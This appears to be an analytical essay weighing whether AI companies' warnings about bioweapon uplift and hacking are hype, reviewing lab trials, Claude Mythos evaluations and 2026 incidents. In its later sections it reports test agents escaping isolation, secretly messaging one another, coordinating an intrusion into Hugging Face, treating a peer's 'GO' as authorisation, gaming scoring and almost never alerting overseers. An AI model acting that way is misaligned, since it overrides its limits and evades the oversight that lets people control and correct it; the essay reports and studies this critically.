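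Self-interest can also lead companies to play down dangers. Swoboda and his co-authors observe that tobacco and energy companies typically minimised the risks of their products. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A critic who distrusts a company's warnings because it wants money should distrust its reassurances for the same reason.

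In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Guardian, 2025), David Shariatmadari observes that people have "every incentive to disbelieve" Yudkowsky and Soares. He also recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. A failed prediction, like a motive to exaggerate, is a reason to give a person's next forecast less weight, but Shariatmadari points out that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

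Motive matters most when the only evidence for a warning is the speaker's word. If a company reports that its model helped novices with laboratory work and publishes the method, other people can repeat the trial, so the company's reasons for running it hardly matter. The company may still publish only the trials that suit it, so outsiders would also need to see the ones it left out.

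## 2025 to 2026: are warnings about biological weapons and hacking marketing?

Many of the most specific warnings about misuse come from AI companies and concern their own products. A critic who calls such a warning marketing may mean that the product can't do what the company fears, that it can but older and cheaper products already could, or only that the company profits from talking about a real danger. Tests can show whether a product has an ability and whether that ability is new, but not why the company announced it. Since 2025, researchers outside the companies have run such tests for biology and hacking.

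### OpenAI's warning of June 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models might help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk class in its safety framework. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company was less worried about completely unknown threats than about people copying what experts already knew well.

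Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI was "bragging" that its models might be able to build "brand-new bioweapons". OpenAI had said nearly the opposite, and Futurism's article later quotes Heidecke on the point. A machine that invented new diseases would be ahead of most biologists, while one that helped a beginner repeat known work would only have to explain what experts already understand. A critic who repeated the claim about new bioweapons unchecked would be engaging in what Vinsel calls criti-hype.

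Futurism made a better point when it objected that OpenAI was still building models it expected to be dangerous. But that objection is strong only if the warning is true. The writer seems to have thought it might be true, and went on to imagine a US government agency using such models to harm people.

Heidecke also said that safeguards would have to be nearly perfect, and that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many. An advertiser wouldn't normally choose a standard this hard to meet. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a poisoner rewords his request 100 times. If each try is independent, he has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A filter that missed one request in 100,000 would cut his chance to 0.1 percent, but a thousand people who each tried 100 times would still get about one answer in total.

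The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" risk in biology. The company called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. The rating therefore shows only that OpenAI couldn't rule the danger out.

Companies have also published results that make their models look harmless. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement over the internet, which was not statistically significant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early Anthropic trials, one with 30 experts and one with 8 people in a laboratory, that found no clear benefit. A company that only wanted to frighten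 people would have kept these results to itself. But the results don't prove good faith, since a finding of no danger helps a company justify releasing its model.

Later models did better in tests that involved no lab work. The table includes a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results about 2.5-fold, and a 2026 study of 57 novices in which those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the novices worked entirely on computers, and making a virus also takes clean technique and the ability to notice when something in a dish has gone wrong.

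### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, came from the Boston area and had almost no laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

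The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial that 40.4 percent would do so with AI and 18.8 percent without it.

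This result is the best evidence for critics who think the companies exaggerated. People who expected the chatbots of mid-2025 to help many beginners complete this work were wrong by a wide margin. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay by one of the trial's organisers for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates.

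But there were only nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

The partial results slightly favoured AI. In growing human cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI gives no help or that it improves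 success by 40 percent.

Participants with AI thought it less helpful by the end than near the start, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Critics of hype could cite this as an example of a product's reputation growing among people who can't use it. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Improvement in a laboratory also doesn't translate directly into danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double, though that would still be a serious increase.

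### What the trial cannot show about later models

The trial tested models from one summer, and four new ones came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. A real attacker could practise for much longer, but would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate steps into one project, all of which the trial left out.

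Whether the result holds for later models depends on why the beginners failed. If they understood what to do but lacked the manual skill, better advice may change little, but if the advice was wrong, a better model could help a great deal.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined this using the participants' chats and notebooks. It focused on the task of joining pieces of DNA, where the AI group had done worse. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and the right way to join them, a problem that a computer can solve.

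Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The original analysis had instead counted the 56 who requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41 percent of the 29 but only 21 percent of the 56. The lower rate had made it look as if most people failed because of poor hands-on skill.

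If the 31 people who went wrong at this stage had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, the total would have risen from 12 to about 25. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect future trials to find more uplift. Only another trial with people can confirm that, and the METR essay proposes running one about every six months.

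*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), published a week earlier, argues that people rely too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, and experts had expected beginners to need a mentor for that. But only five of the group's 76 members completed the core tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle.

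Findings of no danger need the same scrutiny as warnings. *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a small trial in which beginners had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or a competitor, Kimi K3. The company says the study was not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. Because the trial only compared two models, it can't show how much either one helps beyond what the internet already provides. It was also too small to rule out an effect. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and these should be more informative.

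### Help for trained people

Warnings about biological weapons also cover attackers with more skill or resources than a beginner with a chatbot. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, includes a trial with biologists trained to doctoral level. Those who used AI scored an average of 0.64 for their written plans, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the graders didn't consider even the best plans fully workable. In June 2026 the company wrote that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it has no safeguards, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

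These are the company's own tests, so they deserve less trust than Hong's trial. But they don't seem like simple boasting, because a company looking for the most frightening headline would have claimed CB-2 as well. Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, since crossing CB-2 would also have brought pressure for stronger safeguards.

Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, also says that AI amplifies existing expertise, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting. The summary adds that in September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of researchers trying to use Claude for possibly dangerous work with viruses or toxins, and that some of the researchers got around its restrictions. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics,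 so these cases don't prove that anyone was planning an attack.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* complains that the debate swings between two fantasies, a harmless chatbot that summarises articles and a machine that decides on its own to wage biological war. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project, but argues that the danger is AI making the work easier for people who already want to do harm. This resembles the one-myth claim, except that the argument leads towards concern about misuse instead of away from it.

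A warning can also be both sincere and profitable. In November 2026 Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that Britain had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to stop AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon and to use AI to find new medicines. The companies get publicity and a showcase for their products, but that doesn't make the danger less real.

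### Claude Mythos Preview and its doubters

The dispute over hacking intensified on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of flaws, one of them 27 years old, and had turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its previous leading model.

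*Mythical Threats* (Lusthaus, 2026) describes two camps in the argument that followed, hype merchants and sceptics. Some sceptics dismissed the news as a "nothingburger". They could easily criticise the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving early, "at least in this area". He also feared that every criminal and terrorist might become able to hack any major infrastructure, but that fear doesn't depend on AI being superintelligent.

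The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport replied to Friedman in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* Newport accepts that AI can hack. He points out that in a 2024 study GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of the known flaws researchers gave it, and that Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding over 500 unknown ones. On a standard test, Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent, which he considers solid but incremental progress. That description is fair, but the failure rate also fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent.

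Newport also reports a security researcher's finding that the Firefox attacks worked only with common protections disabled. Anthropic's own figures support this doubt. In tests on a copy of the browser without some of its defences, Mythos succeeded 72 percent of the time, but nearly always by using the same two flaws, which had since been repaired. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the rate fell to 4.4 percent. Newport concludes that readers should almost entirely discount the companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. This is sensible as long as readers don't assume that unchecked claims are false.

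Bruce Schneier, who in 2023 had attributed the fear of terrorist misuse to a faction he called warriors, was less consistent. In an interview posted on Schneier on Security as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, he said that, on the evidence so far, Anthropic's Mythos model might not be a great advance. But in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, posted on the same site, he and David Lie called Anthropic's decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness".

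Schneier and Lie mainly complained that Anthropic had left out information. Anthropic said that security contractors had checked 198 of Mythos's reports and agreed with the model's severity rating 89 percent of the time. It didn't say how often Mythos had raised false alarms before those reports were selected. If a model reports thousands of imaginary flaws along with hundreds of real ones, skilled people still have to sort them, so it would be much less useful to an amateur.

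They nevertheless took the danger seriously, which suggests they didn't think the whole affair was an advertisement. They thought Mythos would do worst on unfamiliar software, such as the programs that run factories and medical devices, but that an attacker who knew one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacked. Lentzos made a similar point about biology.

### What the small-model comparison tested

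Both Newport and Schneier relied on a claim that smaller and cheaper models can find the same flaws. The claim comes from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Stanislav Fort, who works for AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. Fort took some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code, and asked small models to examine it. All eight recognised the flaw behind Anthropic's leading example, an attack on the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

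Fort gave the small models only the relevant code and asked whether it contained a flaw, whereas Mythos had started with the whole codebase. He says his experiments don't show that small models could find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* (2026), an essay on the sceptics' case, adds that the small models received hints about what to look for.

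Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test that a reader had suggested. He gave six models the FreeBSD code before and after its repair, three times each. They recognised the flaw in all 18 tries on the broken version, but also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 tries on the repaired version. With so many false alarms, the models were not good detectors, even though they never missed the real flaw.

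If a program had 10,000 pieces of code and 10 contained a flaw, a model that flagged all 10 and two-thirds of the sound pieces would produce 6,670 warnings, and somebody would have to check 667 of them for every real flaw. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code may be far lower, because the repaired code in Fort's test closely resembled the broken version and his instructions encouraged the models to look for flaws. Still, his test doesn't show that a small model could have replaced Mythos.

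As the claim spread, it also came to look better supported than it was. Newport cited Fort's experiment and, separately, a report from the head of Hugging Face that small models had recovered much of the same analysis. A reader commented under his article that the two were the same experiment. Schneier and Lie also cited Fort's experiment. When several sceptics agree because they have read the same test, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence. This test came from AISLE, which sells a rival approach. Its business depends on the idea that the system around a model matters more than the model, just as Anthropic's depends on having the best model.

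Fort has better evidence than the small-model test. AISLE says outsiders have confirmed over 180 flaws that its system found in more than 30 projects. In a reply to a version of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* on LessWrong, Fort called the small-model tests "toy experiments" and said that AISLE's record on real software matched and sometimes surpassed that of Mythos. If he is right, skilled people with other models could already do much of what Anthropic described, which is a good reason to doubt that the ability was new but not that it exists.

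### Finding a flaw and using it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw from building an exploit (the code that takes advantage of the flaw), two abilities that the argument had mixed together.

Epoch AI thinks the sceptics may be partly right about Mythos's ability to find flaws. After Mythos appeared, serious flaws reported by 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a program whose code had already been checked unusually thoroughly with other AI tools. Curl's lead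 maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than those tools. Curl's maintainers and Cloudflare noticed that Mythos raised few false alarms, which partly answers Schneier and Lie's question.

The evidence on building exploits favours Anthropic, and Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's hacking abilities aren't just hype. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics saw no gap between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

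Fort's comparison mostly tested whether models could recognise flaws. The small models did suggest ways of exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, but none came up with Mythos's method of delivering the attack in 15 separate parts, and Fort didn't run any of their suggestions. So even if sceptics are right that many models can recognise the flaws, it doesn't follow that those models are all equally dangerous.

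### Tests on a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provided the kind of independent check that Newport wanted. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment.

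In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show how much it had improved on "The Last Ones". If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. Its success on "Cooling Tower", the industrial network, is more informative because no model had finished that network before.

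These results are strong evidence that the ability is real, and they count against Newport's view that progress was incremental. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace. AISI couldn't say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

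AISI acknowledges that the simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave Mythos access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

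A hypothetical example shows how much a defender could lower an attack's chance of success. Suppose Mythos finishes 30 percent of its attacks on an undefended network, but on a defended one each of the 32 steps also has a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who stops the attack. It would get through all 32 steps undetected only about 19 percent of the time, so its success rate would fall to about 6 percent. Those odds might satisfy a bank, but a criminal who attacked 50 hospitals at that rate would still expect to get into about three of them.

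### If the ability is not new

Newport and Schneier mostly argue that Mythos is less of an advance than Anthropic suggested. If they are right, Anthropic deserves less attention, but the danger is more widespread than the company implied. Withholding Mythos from the public would then provide very little protection, because an attacker could download another model and use it without any company monitoring them. The smallest model in Fort's test cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure usage. A politician who stopped worrying about hospital computers after hearing that Mythos was "mostly marketing hype" would be making a mistake.

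Cheap models also help defenders. Fort argues that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. This benefits organisations that search their own software and install fixes quickly, but it does little for a hospital that can't do either, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan strongly emphasise resilience.

The remaining charge, that the warning was also good publicity, is the easiest to accept. Project Glasswing brought Anthropic's newest model into some of the world's largest technology companies and was widely reported. OpenAI soon announced that it also had a hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that was too dangerous to release to the public.

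Schneier and Lie care less about the publicity than about the power that comes with it. One company decided which systems to protect first, and people who depend on a hospital or power grid not on its list had no say. They want independent audits, compulsory reporting of how models perform overall, and paid access for outside researchers. If Anthropic had published how often Mythos was wrong as well as how often it was right, critics could have settled much of the argument without guessing at the company's motives.

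## 2026: AI agents that broke into real systems, and how the critics explain such failures

AISI tested Mythos on imitation networks. By July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into real organisations' computers, which nobody had told them to attack. Agents are AI models that can run programs and act on a computer as well as answer questions. Bender and Hanna had described that spring how they thought agents go wrong, so the summer's events test their account.

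### A text generator connected to other software

In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on "the existential threat of AI". A week later, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel and mocked them with Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University. In one clip the AI researcher David Krueger said that people who fear losing control of AI are thinking of agents, not chatbots. Bender answered that an agent is a text generator someone has connected to other software, so that "random actions" happen in the world. Hanna agreed that the danger depends on what people connect it to and how much control they give up. She complained that Krueger talked about autonomous machines but ignored which critical systems people were connecting them to. In her view, this shifted responsibility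 away from the many officials and managers who make those decisions.

This is an account of accidents. A language model produces plausible text, somebody lets that text control a valve or a bank account, and eventually an error in the text causes a harmful action. The model doesn't need to be intelligent for this to happen. A power company can use this account by listing every system that a model can operate and finding out who approved each connection. In June, Bender and Hanna raised a similar question about emergency services. Their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, covered Seattle's use of AI to process 911 calls, and they asked whether a language model would decide who needs an ambulance.

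Bender and Hanna rejected the panel's main fear completely. When Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, Bender joked that she would be too, because it was "never gonna happen". Hanna called it an "imaginary scenario". But Bender did think that something less intelligent than people could wipe them out. After Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the smartest species puts the others in cages, she replied that plenty of viruses and bacteria could "take us out".

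Maréchal objected to the panel's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. She said that people who discuss nuclear weapons understand that humans decide how many to build and when to use them, whereas the panel attributed the decisions to an imaginary future machine. She is right that people remain responsible for what they build, but AI agents, unlike bombs, can choose their own targets. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody at OpenAI had chosen.

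### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including a research model it did not plan to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software to break into and must retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave one another messages on a shared internal service and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

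The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Other agents then took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that its customers' data was not affected.

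OpenAI describes several human failures that contributed:

- In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp the significance of this.
- OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and resumed the tests before it understood how the agents had been communicating.
- It did not apply the safeguards that it uses in its public products.
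- It did not run the monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

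The investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact private information. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on AI, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the huge number of transcripts. They admit that while drafting the report they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They stand by their conclusions, but a regulator with its own powers wouldn't have had to worry about being invited back.

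### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had entered the working systems of three real organisations. A misconfigured test had given them access. The models reacted differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

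Anthropic had told the models that they were in a fictional scenario and should find a piece of secret information on another machine. The models used basic techniques, and the earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, an Associated Press report. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that Claude took the real systems to be part of the exercise.

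Anthropic says it ran the tests without the monitoring and misuse filters it normally uses for public models. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The earliest break-ins had therefore gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in about 47,000. A trial of a few hundred runs would probably miss a problem that rare, but at the same incident rate, a company that did a million runs would have about 21 incidents. If most of the 141,006 runs had no internet connection, the rate among connected runs would be much higher, because the others couldn't have reached a real company.

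Another case became public in September. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

### How well "random actions" describes the attacks

Bender and Hanna's account fits Anthropic's cases almost perfectly. People told a model that its surroundings were fictional, connected it to the real internet by mistake and didn't monitor it. Investigators can explain the break-ins without deciding whether the model had intentions.

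The account also covers OpenAI's failures in connecting and supervising the agents, but "random" is a poor description of what the agents did. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps, and at each step an agent chooses randomly from ten options, only one of which works. It would succeed on average once in 10 billion tries. If 1,200 agents each tried once a minute for five days, they would make fewer than 9 million tries, and the chance that even one succeeded would be less than 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and real intrusions allow for mistakes, but a long attack clearly requires more than random choices.

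The trouble also began mostly with tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 tasks were 22 percent of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93 percent of those that came up on the message board during the attack, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat.

They also organised the work. METR describes one agent that sent hundreds of assignments to others, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. This was pointless, because many agents had already found a way to produce the text they needed, and OpenAI's scoring didn't check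 how they had got it.

Bender made her remark in passing on a comic podcast, about ten weeks before the attack. She may have meant only that an agent does things that no responsible person chose, and in that sense she was right about Hugging Face. Her description of agents as text generators also fits the attack better than the word "random" does, since an agent that reads a message board full of plans for an attack may well produce more such plans.

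One exchange that OpenAI published shows how this can happen. An agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that actually alerted it.

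The choice of word affects what precautions people take. An engineer who expects random mistakes will assume that several agents are unlikely to make the same one at once. Suppose three agents check a plant's controls and each goes wrong 1 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three go wrong together once in a million checks. If any agent that goes wrong persuades the other two, all three go wrong about 3 percent of the time, which is worse than using one agent. Bender and Hanna's advice to ask what people have connected to a critical system still applies, but the answer has to include the connections between agents.

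Hanna had also said in May that high scores on coding tests don't show what AI can do in the real world. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a real company's systems, but it didn't show whether they can do the other jobs that such tests are supposed to measure.

### Khlaaf on negligence

Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, discussed the attack in an early September interview with PBS, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She said that calling the agents rogue excuses OpenAI, which had trained them to hack and to collaborate, given them the tools, left them unmonitored and then acted surprised. The agents' talk of sacrifice reminded her of hackers' message boards from the early 2000s, and she wanted to know what data OpenAI had used to train them.

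Training explains the cooperation much better than chance does, and OpenAI's findings support Khlaaf on this. The company believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training that taught models to work in groups. It also found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during a training run that rewarded them. This is misalignment that resulted from how people trained the system.

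OpenAI also confirms much of what she said about supervision. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Afterwards it tested the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

Some of Khlaaf's charges went further. She said OpenAI set an impossible task "just to see what happens", whereas METR says the test's developers made some tasks impossible by accident. She called the isolated environment very insecure. OpenAI says it had tested the environment and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. METR did not check OpenAI's report. Even if OpenAI is right, a safety engineer expects unknown flaws and adds further barriers to guard against them.

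When the interviewer asked about fears that AI will escape control, Khlaaf compared AI to nuclear power. The reaction at Chernobyl got out of control, she said, but that didn't make the plant superintelligent. She accepted that people could build AI with a "runaway and catastrophic effect", and said the cause would be negligence, not intelligence.

But negligence and capability can both be causes. A company that leaves a model unattended is at fault however capable the model is, and a more capable model can do more harm. If OpenAI had left a much weaker model unattended in the same environment, that model probably couldn't have escaped. As models improve, relying on a precaution that used to be adequate can become negligent, so the companies and their regulators need to keep measuring what the models can do.

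Khlaaf also rejected a claim by Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, that the incident seemed more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Khlaaf objected that METR had the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs. The lack of logs is a good reason to doubt conclusions about why the agents acted, but a weaker reason to doubt that they coordinated, because they did so through the messages. Cotra's "halfway" is hard to assess because there is no scale for measuring takeovers. The attack on Hugging Face died down after many of the test runs ended, and OpenAI began stopping the rest on 19 July, once it had noticed the attack.

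### Whether criminals could do the same

The interviewer also asked what would happen if a hostile government or company deliberately used similar models for attacks. Khlaaf answered that models with hacking abilities had been freely available for some time, but that an attack on this scale still took millions of dollars' worth of computing. She said governments could afford that but had always been able to hire human hackers, and that she had seen no increase in people spending such sums on attacks.

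This argument is reasonable for now, but it depends on the price of an attack. If an attack costs $5 million today and the cost halves every six months, it will cost less than $80,000 in three years, which a criminal gang could pay. Khlaaf suspects that OpenAI is exaggerating the threat to sell its models as a defence, and she notes that AI-written code is often insecure. Even if she is right about OpenAI's motive, hospitals would still need to prepare for cheaper attacks.

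Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face had to use Chinese models to respond to the attack, because OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted the hacking abilities of their leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in September that they had trusted AI companies too much. They could cite Hugging Face's experience in favour of open models, although attackers could download those models too.

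### Was the attack a publicity stunt?

Some people suspected that OpenAI had staged the attack or was exploiting it. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, calling the company's statement a "PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He had a point about the tone, since Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative of the times we are in* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the incident highlighted how good the company's models were at cybersecurity.

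But the order of events counts against staging. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI says it did not link the intrusion to its agents until 20 July. OpenAI also kept quiet about the German wiki until Reuters reported it, which would be strange if it wanted credit for dangerous agents.

In the Platformer column, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answered readers on social media who had called the attack marketing or said that agents have no intentions. Their claims were cruder than those of the critics who had written books. Newton replied that AI companies are responsible for what their models do but do not fully control them. Hanna could accept both statements without changing her view of superintelligence.

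### The podcast after the attack

Bender and Hanna returned to the subject in an episode recorded on 3 August. According to its notes, OpenAI's "products caused" a cyber incident, which leaves the responsibility with the company. They mainly criticise Sam Altman's claim that the Singularity had already arrived, and the media that repeated it. The hack is indeed no evidence that a machine has become conscious or surpassed humanity. But people who reject Altman's claim can still want to know how 700 agents came to attack the same company.

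In an episode recorded on 16 November, Bender and Hanna discussed the US elections. According to the notes, voters had widely rejected AI boosters and new data centres, but leading Democrats were responding by moving closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". The notes cite a report on the Democrats' discussions of AI safety for 2028 and criticism of a permitting bill that opponents call a gift to data centre companies. They also list a news item about AI "screwing up air traffic control", a safety-critical system of the kind Hanna had asked about in May.

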